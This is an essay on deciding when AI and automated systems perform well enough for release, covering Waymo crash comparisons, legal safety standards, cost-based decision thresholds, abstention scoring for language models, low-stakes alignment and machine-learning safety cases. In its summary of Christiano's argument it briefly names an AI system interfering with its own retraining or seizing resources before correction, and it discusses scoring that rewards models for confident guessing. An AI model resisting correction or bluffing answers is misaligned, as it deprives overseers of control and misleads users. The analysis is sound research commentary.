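Nobody can randomly assign a city's car journeys to human and automated drivers, so comparisons on the road rely on crash records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer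 injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are some of its counts of crashes in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
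| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The pedestrian figure is based on only seven crashes. Chance alone could move that count to anywhere between about 3 and 14, which would put the reduction between 84 and 97 percent, a large improvement even at the low end.

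The number of crashes that human drivers would have had is an estimate, and Waymo builds it in several steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
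3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because according to a national estimate 32 percent of them never reach the police.

The choice of place makes a big difference. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90 percent below the local benchmark but would be only 66 percent below the Phoenix benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 percent.

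A careless comparison can also use mismatched units. When two human drivers collide, it counts as one crash, but both cars' miles count towards the human total, whereas Waymo's mileage includes only its own cars. Waymo therefore counts the vehicles involved in crashes, both for human drivers and for its own cars. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes by human mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

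The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It warns that the federal and Californian databases of automated-car crashes don't make such comparisons easy, partly because companies need not report their mileage. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. For crashes overall, the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, the city where Waymo reports its larger reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog suggests that the San Francisco figure may be low because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. IIHS is independent of Waymo, although Waymo's page quotes its research chief under "research partners".

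*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. If one type of crash has fallen by less than the rest, it should make up a larger share of the remaining crashes. Waymo's counts fit this pattern. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and about 48 percent of Waymo's. The mix can't show whether a fleet is safer overall, but it provides a check that doesn't depend on an estimate of human mileage.

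Streetsblog USA also objects that the human baseline is far too low a bar because it includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Its researchers have long been interested in a stricter baseline, however. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the search for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", and the company compares its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest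 cars with modern driver assistance.

A careful driver would need fewer than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes to match Waymo's overall rate. That seems unlikely, because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones. So Waymo's cars probably have a lower rate of injury crashes than careful drivers, but this is an inference from the size of the gap, not a measurement.

The record covers fewer situations than human drivers face. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's cities also get little snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. The company doesn't report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few to show a significant difference in deaths. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the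 driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are reliable only if the simulations are accurate.

### The argument from fewer harms

Figures like Waymo's support a simple argument for release. If a system will cause fewer injuries and deaths than whatever it replaces, it is good enough, because keeping it off the road means accepting more victims than necessary. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving called this condition a "positive balance of risks", which engineers now call a positive risk balance. The commission treated it as necessary for approving automated cars, but whether it is also sufficient is more controversial.

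The calculation depends on what the system replaces. At Waymo's overall rate, its cars have 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. If every taxi ride replaces a drive of the same length, injuries fall by 82 percent. But if the rides mostly replace train journeys, they add car traffic, and injuries could rise. Leaving aside the risks of train travel, injuries rise if fewer than 18 percent of Waymo's miles replace human driving. Even an increase in total driving of less than 80 percent does harm if few human-driven miles disappear, so Waymo uses the wrong measure when it answers this concern by saying that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent.

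Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that reducing total harm isn't enough, partly because risk may shift from one group of people to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and automated cars would injure 20 in cars and 30 on foot. The total falls by half, but pedestrians, who don't benefit from the ride, suffer 50 percent more injuries. Someone who counts every injury equally would still release the cars, but someone who thinks it is wrong to make passengers safer by putting other people at greater risk would not.

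Developers can check for such a shift by scoring each group separately. Waymo's data show no shift towards pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, since injury crashes with each group fell by more than 80 percent. A shift within a group could still go undetected, for example if the cars were safer for adult pedestrians but less safe for children. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant gives better advice than the phone staff in English but worse in Polish, the average may improve while Polish-speaking customers are worse off.

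Koopman's other concern is mistakes that no attentive human would make. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person who did this could not defend themselves by pointing to years of driving without an accident. Koopman thinks an automated car should be held to the same standard, so that negligent driving remains unacceptable even if total injuries fall.

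People who count only total harm can reply that a broken leg is just as bad when a drunk driver causes it, and that banning the safer car means more broken legs. This is a strong argument against keeping automated cars off the road because of a single strange crash, but a weaker one for leaving a known fault in place. Every car with the same software may respond to the same situation in the same way, and pedestrians who have learned what to expect from human drivers can't protect themselves against behaviour they have never seen. Requiring the cars to cause less harm in total, and the company to repair such faults promptly, gives weight to both arguments.

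Waiting for a better car also causes deaths. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the effects of allowing automated cars in the United States once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

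The case for releasing automated cars before they are much safer than human drivers depends partly on how people react to the crashes that still happen. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars would take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year. If cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in ten years either way, releasing the early cars now would save 4,000 lives in the meantime. But if crashes by the early cars turn the public against the technology, the better cars might be delayed by two years. Those cars would save 3,600 lives a year, so the delay would lead to 7,200 more deaths, which is more than the number of lives the early release saved.

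It also depends on knowing that the early cars are 10 percent safer. Proving even a 20 percent reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator that allows such cars therefore has to rely on less direct evidence, and may allow some that are worse than human drivers. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes is much easier to establish than the marginal improvement in the RAND scenario.

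### Three legal standards

Lawmakers have chosen different baselines. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The invented car with 6 injuries per 10 million miles would achieve the second aim, a positive risk balance, if it replaced average drivers, but it would not achieve the first.

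British courts already use a similar phrase when they judge whether somebody drove carelessly, asking what a competent and careful driver would have done. This test works well for a single event such as the Cruise crash, because a court can examine what happened and what a good driver would have seen. The test is harder to turn into a crash rate, for the same reason that Waymo couldn't calculate one for attentive drivers.

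Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it sets no figure. Providers have to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which makes something like the best available system a baseline. They must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Buyers can then compare products, but providers, standards bodies and eventually courts have to decide what is accurate enough to be "appropriate".

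The duty does not apply yet, and when it does, it will not directly cover a pedestrian detector in an ordinary car or most uses of a general assistant. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which are to take its requirements into account later. An assistant becomes high-risk mainly through its use, so the same model could need to meet Article 15 when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when it suggests a recipe.

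The American rule for automatic emergency braking sets a fixed threshold and makes no comparison with human drivers. Under the version that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted in 2024, testers drive a car towards a dummy pedestrian, and the car must stop without touching it. In some tests an adult dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and in another a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Testers repeat some scenarios in the dark, and the highest test speed is about 40 miles per hour. To catch cars that brake unnecessarily, they also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars, where the system must not brake hard.

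A manufacturer knows what its car must do to pass, and anybody with a test track and the right dummies can check the result. This avoids arguments about what careful drivers would do or what accuracy is appropriate. But the rule covers only the scenarios on the list, and none of the dummies represents a wheelchair user or a cyclist, so a car that passes may still fail to recognise some of the people it meets on the road.

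## When approximate performance is enough

A detector that fails the American braking tests may still be good enough for another job, such as finding photographs of pedestrians in a large archive. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) defines "good enough" in this sense in *Model Evaluation*. She writes mainly about scientific models, such as simulations of floods and storms, but states her definitions for tools in general.

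A tool is adequate for a purpose on one occasion if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise to hazardous levels within 48 hours. A claim that the model is adequate applies to those forecasters using their usual method in ordinary circumstances, including working computers and a climate like today's. A detector that stopped a car for one child was adequate on that occasion, but the decision to release it should depend on whether it is adequate for that type of use.

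Fitness, unlike adequacy, comes in degrees. Some purposes can be achieved more or less fully, so Parker ranks the possible results from least acceptable to best. A model is fitter if it is very likely to achieve a higher-ranked result.

Parker's main point is that a model has to suit its subject, user, method, circumstances and goal all at once. Very accurate equations can be too complex to explain anything to a particular user. A simplification may be harmless with one way of estimating the starting conditions but amplify the errors of another. By the same reasoning, an unchanged detector can become inadequate because someone mounts the camera lower. Large errors in one part of a model don't always make it inadequate, because another part may compensate for them. Weather forecasters, for example, routinely correct their models' known biases.

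One objection is that all this is too much to check, so evaluators will often not know whether a model is adequate. Parker replies that they can look for an easier purpose that is still worth achieving. A climate model that can't predict warming to within a given margin may still show what is possible. A detector that isn't good enough to operate the brakes may be good enough to sound a warning, provided it doesn't sound so many that drivers switch it off.

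Adequacy is also harder to judge when the people who make something don't know what others will use it for. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can fail as a standard for data in this situation. The developers of a general assistant are in a similar position. They can test it for some common uses, but a retailer or a hospital has to judge whether it is good enough for its own.

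### One program, two jobs

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Daniel Berry gives an example in which the same scores are acceptable for one use but not another. He imagines two systems that find stop signs in images. One collects training images for the other, which has to recognise signs from a moving car. Suppose developers use the same program for both. Given 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, it returns 400, of which 190 contain one. Its recall is 95 percent and its precision 47.5 percent.

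This is useful for collecting images, because looking through 400 images and throwing out 210 is much less work than looking through all 1,000. In the car, nobody has time to check a report before the car has to brake. More than half of the reports would be false, and drivers behind could run into a car that kept stopping for no visible reason.

Berry therefore proposes that the requirement for such a system consist of the measures, their acceptable values, and the facts about the context that explain those values. These facts include which measure matters more, whether people will check the outputs, and how long a check takes. He suggests setting the acceptable values at the recall and precision of the experts who label the test images, which he guesses are about 99 percent for stop signs.

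By that standard, the program isn't good enough even for collecting images. Checkers can remove false reports, but they never see the ten signs that the program missed, so recall after checking is at most 95 percent. If the missed signs are a random ten, the collectors can make up for them by starting with about 50 more images. But if all ten were covered in snow, the detector trained on the collection may never learn to recognise a snowy sign. The requirement should therefore limit misses in important slices, such as snowy signs, as well as total misses.

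Berry concedes that his requirements are as vague as "friendly user interface", and that somebody still has to decide what to do when a system narrowly misses one value and comfortably meets the others. He undersells the proposal, because anyone with the test images can check whether recall is at least 95 percent. The choice of 95 percent remains a matter of judgement.

### A threshold from the costs

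Human performance is one source of acceptable values, and the costs of the two kinds of error are another. Suppose a detector reports a probability *p* that somebody is in the road. If the car drives on, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of not braking for a real person. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which is the same as

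*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability that a person is in the road exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Just above that threshold, the road will be empty in almost 99 of 100 cases. If a lorry is following closely, braking for nothing might be ten times as bad as before, which would raise the threshold to 10/(10 + 99), or about 9 percent.

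The formula also gives a threshold for Berry's image collection. A false report wastes one look at an image. With 200 signs in 1,000 images, finding a replacement for a missed sign by hand takes five looks on average. Checking the missed image would have taken one look anyway, so a miss adds four. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The same program can serve both jobs better if its developers set a different threshold for each, although they may find that no threshold makes it good enough for the car.

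A car can also do something between driving on and braking hard. With these invented costs, slowing down is often best:

| Action | Cost if nobody is there | Cost if somebody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 99 |
| Slow down gently | 0.1 | 20 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the expected losses in pairs shows that the car should drive on below a probability of about 0.13 percent, slow down between 0.13 and 4.3 percent, and brake hard above that. Adding slowing down as a cautious, low-loss option raises the threshold for hard braking from 1 percent to 4.3 percent, so the car makes fewer frightening stops.

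The calculation is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. If a detector reports 0.05 percent for a type of figure that is really a person 3 percent of the time, the car will drive on when it should slow down. Testers can check a forecast of 30 percent with a few hundred cases, but they need thousands to check a forecast of 0.1 percent.

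Somebody also has to put numbers on the harms. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £10 in delay and risk, and hitting a person costs £1 million. The car should then stop whenever the probability that someone is in its path exceeds about 1 in 100,000, and with a mediocre detector it would hardly move. Raising that threshold until the ride is smooth would mean accepting more collisions than the stated costs justify. The developers should instead improve the detector or make the car drive more slowly, which makes a miss less harmful.

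### Errors that do little harm

Some errors, such as a song recommendation that the listener skips, do little harm wherever they occur. Others do little harm only because somebody notices them in time. If an assistant puts the wrong employer's name in a cover letter, the applicant will probably see it before sending it. A user who asks for the longest river and gets "Mississippi" probably won't notice the error. Errors also do less harm when the user can undo the result. An assistant that drafts an email without sending it leaves the user time to correct it.

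The harm from missing a pedestrian depends largely on where the person is. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues suggest in *From Evaluation to Verification* that a detector may be allowed to miss some distant pedestrians but must not miss any who are relevant to safety. They tested an image-recognition network on 486 simulated street images containing 1,196 pedestrians. The overlap between the pixels it marked as a pedestrian and the correct ones fell roughly linearly with distance. They were also able to choose a detection criterion under which the network found every pedestrian within a given distance.

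That is encouraging, but they chose the criterion using the same test images, so they would need new images to confirm the result. Even 1,196 successes on new images would only rule out a miss rate above about 0.25 percent. The original images all showed daytime scenes from one simulated town.

Distance is a convenient but rough proxy for danger, since a person 40 metres ahead who is stepping off the kerb matters more than one standing 10 metres away behind a wall. Lyssenko and colleagues describe a more direct test by Philion and colleagues, which counts a miss as relevant if the car would have planned a different action had it detected the person. Missing the second of two people crossing side by side, for example, isn't relevant if the car stops for the first anyway. The test requires the whole car's planning software, so a company that supplies only the detector can't run it alone.

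### Five frames instead of one

A car's camera takes many images a second, so a detector that misses a person in one frame may find them in the next. If it misses 10 percent of people in each frame and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in five frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If a person missed in one frame is missed in all of them, the chance is still 10 percent.

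The true figure is usually between these, but often much closer to the worse one than people expect. Suppose the detector never recognises 1 percent of people, perhaps because they are in wheelchairs, and misses everyone else independently from frame to frame, with an overall miss rate of 10 percent per frame. It then misses about 1 percent of people in all five frames, a thousand times as many as if all misses were independent. Using fifty frames instead of five wouldn't help those people. A team can avoid assuming independence by following each person through a video and counting how many people the detector misses throughout.

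More frames also give more chances for false reports. If the detector wrongly reports a person in 1 percent of empty frames, and these errors are independent, a car that brakes on any single report will brake unnecessarily in 4.9 percent of empty five-frame sequences. Requiring two reports out of five lowers that to 0.1 percent but raises the chance of missing a real person from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200. The car also keeps moving while it waits, and at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second it travels 2.3 metres in five frames.

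Different detectors can complement each other better than repeated frames do. Berry describes a company with several programs for a medical task, each with high precision but none able to find more than half of the cases. Because the cases they find overlap only a little, he recommends running all the programs and combining their reports. If two programs each find 100 of 200 cases and have only 10 in common, together they find 190. If their finds were independent, they would have about 50 in common and find only about 150. The company has to measure the overlap because the programs' separate scores don't determine it.

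### People as the safeguard

Developers often rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. Berry's image collection depends on this, but he assumes that the checkers can recognise a stop sign and reports no measurements of how well they do. That is reasonable for stop signs, which people recognise at a glance. It is much less safe to assume that a checker will catch the errors in a legal memo or a medical diagnosis.

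In one trial, GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors who had access to it, which gives some reason to doubt that a person checking a model's work would catch its errors. The doctors were using the model for help, not checking a finished diagnosis, so the trial doesn't measure how many errors a checker would catch. But it does show that people can fail to recognise when a model's answer is better than their own, and people who have that difficulty may also fail to recognise when it is worse.

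Checking is particularly hard when errors are rare and the checker has only seconds. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's software had registered her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to step in when the software failed, had been looking at a phone. The crash shows that a person behind the wheel doesn't automatically provide an independent check on the software, though a single case can't establish how often safety drivers miss such errors.

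Checking written work is more promising, because there is time for it. Suppose a professional spends one hour checking a model's draft and seven hours redoing it if it is bad, which roughly matches GDPval's times. Checking then saves time on average as long as fewer than six in seven drafts are bad. But the saving is only worthwhile if the professional recognises the bad drafts, and even GDPval's experts often disagreed.

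A company can measure how many errors its checkers catch by mixing known errors into their work. Suppose the furniture retailer plants 50 dangerous answers among those its staff review, and they catch 40. Their catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 67 to 89 percent. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, about 1 in 1,000 answers would be dangerous and get past the staff, provided the planted answers are as hard to spot as the real ones. The planted answers have to be rare, because staff who expect frequent dangerous answers will read more carefully than they normally do.

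Staff who review only what a system reports can't find what it left out. In Berry's example, the program discarded 600 images, ten of which contained signs. A random sample of 60 discarded images would contain one sign on average. Staff need to check such samples regularly to estimate recall.

### Declining to answer

An assistant can reduce its errors by declining questions it is likely to get wrong, or by handing them to a person. This is abstention. The share of questions it still answers is its coverage. Suppose the retailer's assistant sorts 1,000 questions by confidence. It is right on 99 percent of the most confident 600, 90 percent of the next 300 and 50 percent of the last 100:

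| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 86 | 8.6% |
| All but the least confident 100 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
| The most confident 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

The assistant has the lowest error rate in the last row, but it gives 320 fewer right answers as well as 80 fewer wrong ones than if it answered everything, and staff have to deal with 400 customers. Suppose handing over a question costs £4, the staff always answer correctly, and a wrong answer from the assistant costs £20. The assistant should answer when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, which means answering 900 questions. If a wrong answer costs £200, the threshold rises to 98 percent and the assistant should answer only 600.

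Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses and no chance if it declines. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

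They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (Their paper prints 2 points for 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.)

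This is the same threshold as before, with the penalty representing the harm of a false answer and the lost point representing the harm of declining when the answer would have been right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the rule to work Chow published in 1970. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that search documents before answering, deducts 4 points for an error, so it rewards answering only at 80 percent confidence or more.

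The choice of scoring can matter more than the differences between models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the proposed penalties to its figures, in points per 100 questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
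| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a 50% threshold | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a 75% threshold | −56 | −201 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate, but it scores far worse with either penalty because it was wrong almost three times as often. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0 and beaten both models. Even the more cautious model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Nobody told the models about these penalties, so the scores measure their usual behaviour and not their ability to follow the rule.

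Models may not follow such a rule even when they are told about it. Moon tested 12 versions of four small, freely available language models. With a stated threshold of 75 percent, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the share they declined by less than one percentage point, so the wording of the prompt affected their behavior far more than the threshold did.

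In another experiment, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still hardly responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). These were mostly very small models, and larger ones do better. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

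A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. The model answers every question, then estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The developer corrects these estimates using questions with known answers, and an ordinary program withholds every answer whose corrected estimate is below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of answers. Moon found that, at a threshold of 50 percent, this worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line when the developer corrected the estimates on the same kind of question. At 75 percent, it did worse than that line when the corrections were learned from one set of trivia questions and applied to another. A retailer should therefore make the corrections using its own customers' questions.

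The scoring rule also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties matching real harm would be impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and the users. This is less of a problem for a single company, which knows its application and can set a higher threshold for questions about fixing bookcases to walls than for questions about colours. They also point out that an assistant can express uncertainty in other ways, such as asking a question. For someone travelling from Venice to Paris, "Which Venice do you mean?" is more helpful than a guess or "I don't know".

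Testers should also count safety refusals separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes a model that detects it can't answer from one that follows a policy against answering dangerous questions. A model that refuses every question about explosives could still guess people's birthdays when it lacks the information.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The calculations so far add up many small losses and compare the totals. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, describes when this is a reasonable way to judge a system. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average performance over a long period matters, and that period has to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

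When approximate performance is enough, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case before release. For example, when users start asking about a new product, an assistant will answer badly for a while. The developers then add those conversations to the training data, and the assistant improves. If each bad answer does little harm, the total harm during this period is small.

Christiano puts the goal in mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost compared with the best alternative, let *k* be the number of decisions before the developers can learn from one and update the system, and let *T* be the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that does what people intend, to grow no faster than

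ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose one decision can cost at most £1, an update takes 100 decisions, and the constant omitted from this kind of formula is 1. After a million decisions, the loss is at most £100,000, or 10p per decision. After 100 million, it is at most £1 million, or 1p per decision. The average loss shrinks towards zero even though the total keeps growing.

We start with a history in which the intended system makes every decision, then replace its first decision with the one the real system made and leave the rest as intended. The change in value is the loss from that first decision. We then replace the second decision, and so on. After the last replacement, the history is the real one, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from the individual decisions. Training that reduces these losses therefore reduces the total.

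This depends on several premises:

- No single decision, and no batch of decisions between two updates, can do much damage compared with everything at stake.
- The developers can measure how good each decision was, at least on average.
- The system can't interfere with its own retraining or take control of resources before they correct it.
- Training does find the improvements that the data make possible.

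The last premise has been proved only for convex training problems, which roughly means problems with a single valley, where every step downhill leads towards the bottom. Training a neural network is not convex. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks in practice, because any difficulty in finding a good solution should also limit the system they are compared with. But they are then compared only with the best system that training can find, which may still be worse than the people who did the job before.

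The premise about measurement is harder to meet. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the true value of a decision when its effects take years to appear. If an assistant tells a customer when a sofa will arrive, the retailer learns within days whether the answer was right. But the developers of an assistant that gives slightly bad pension advice may see no sign of the problem for decades. Retraining on customers' ratings will make the advice more popular without making it better.

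Small decisions can also add up to a large harm that nobody notices. Christiano warns that a situation can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Limiting the harm from each decision doesn't protect against this if the people who supply the training data can't tell that the individual decisions are bad.

The stakes depend on how many decisions a system makes as well as on the consequences of each one. If an assistant answers a million questions a day and its developers update it once a week, it gives seven million answers between updates. A fault that costs users 10p per answer would then cost them £700,000 before the developers correct it. A faster way to withdraw a bad version reduces the stakes even if the assistant itself is no better.

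In a high-stakes situation, one decision can do damage that later training can't repair, so average performance is a poor guide. Suppose one system loses £1 on every decision, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million on each decision and otherwise loses nothing. Their average loss is the same. After 10,000 decisions, the first system's losses are obvious, but the second still has a 99 percent chance of a perfect record. If its owner has only £500,000, its first failure also bankrupts the business, so the owner can't retrain it.

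Whether a situation is low-stakes may depend on whose losses are counted. For a company with thousands of self-driving cars, hitting one pedestrian is a single event in a long record, and the company can use it to improve the software for the whole fleet, but no later improvement makes up for the harm to the person hit. A developer who treats deaths as data for the next update is applying the low-stakes argument where its first premise is false.

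A threshold based on the harm from errors doesn't solve this problem either. As the harm from a miss grows without limit, the threshold for acting falls to zero, and a car that follows it would never drive. Requiring a system to be right in the worst case is no easier, because nobody can check every image or question it might receive.

Developers can often limit the worst harm that a wrong output can cause. A delivery robot that weighs 20 kilograms and moves at walking pace can fail to detect a pedestrian without killing them. An assistant might be allowed to issue refunds of up to £50 on its own, while an ordinary program caps its total refunds at £1,000 a day. However badly the assistant misjudges customers, its refunds can't lose more than that in a day. Engineers can verify the program because it has an exact specification, and they judge the assistant's decisions below the limit by their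 average cost.

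## Making and revising the decision to release

A cap on refunds limits the damage an assistant can do, but somebody still has to decide whether to let it issue refunds. The evidence for that decision is never complete. Developers can make the decision less arbitrary by writing down beforehand what evidence would be enough. They can also keep it reversible by releasing the system to a few users first and withdrawing it if it does badly.

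### Criteria fixed in advance

An acceptance criterion is a condition on the evidence. "Dangerous advice must be rarer than 1 answer in 1,000" isn't one yet, because nobody can observe the true rate. The furniture retailer could require, for example, that its staff check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous advice.

The retailer should write down its criterion for release before anyone sees the results. If the staff find one dangerous answer and the launch date is already public, somebody will argue that the answer wasn't dangerous, or that one dangerous answer in 3,000 was always going to be acceptable. That argument may be right, but people rarely look for reasons to reinterpret a good result. The retailer can still change a written criterion, but everyone can then see the change and ask for the reason.

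Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest three sources for such criteria: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so its users have to get one from experts in the field or from a regulator.

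### Safety cases and AMLAS

A release decision usually rests on many pieces of evidence, and a safety case shows how they support the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly, for instance with a test report, and they record their assumptions. A reader can then find claims that lack evidence, which is much harder to do from test results alone.

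AMLAS describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what environment.
2. They translate these into requirements they can test on a model.
3. They write requirements for the data, then collect and check the data.
4. They train the model and test it themselves.
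5. They verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. They install it in the whole system and test that.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and engineers go back to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second neural network compresses the part of the image around the figure and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is poor, the figure probably doesn't resemble the training data, and the car doesn't brake.

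### What SMIRK has to do

The top claim is that the pedestrian recogniser (the detector and filter together) meets its assigned safety requirements within its operational design domain. That domain covers only a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The claim assumes that the assigned requirements are the right ones, which the safety case for a whole car would have to show.

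SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking when no collision is imminent, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about ghost braking.

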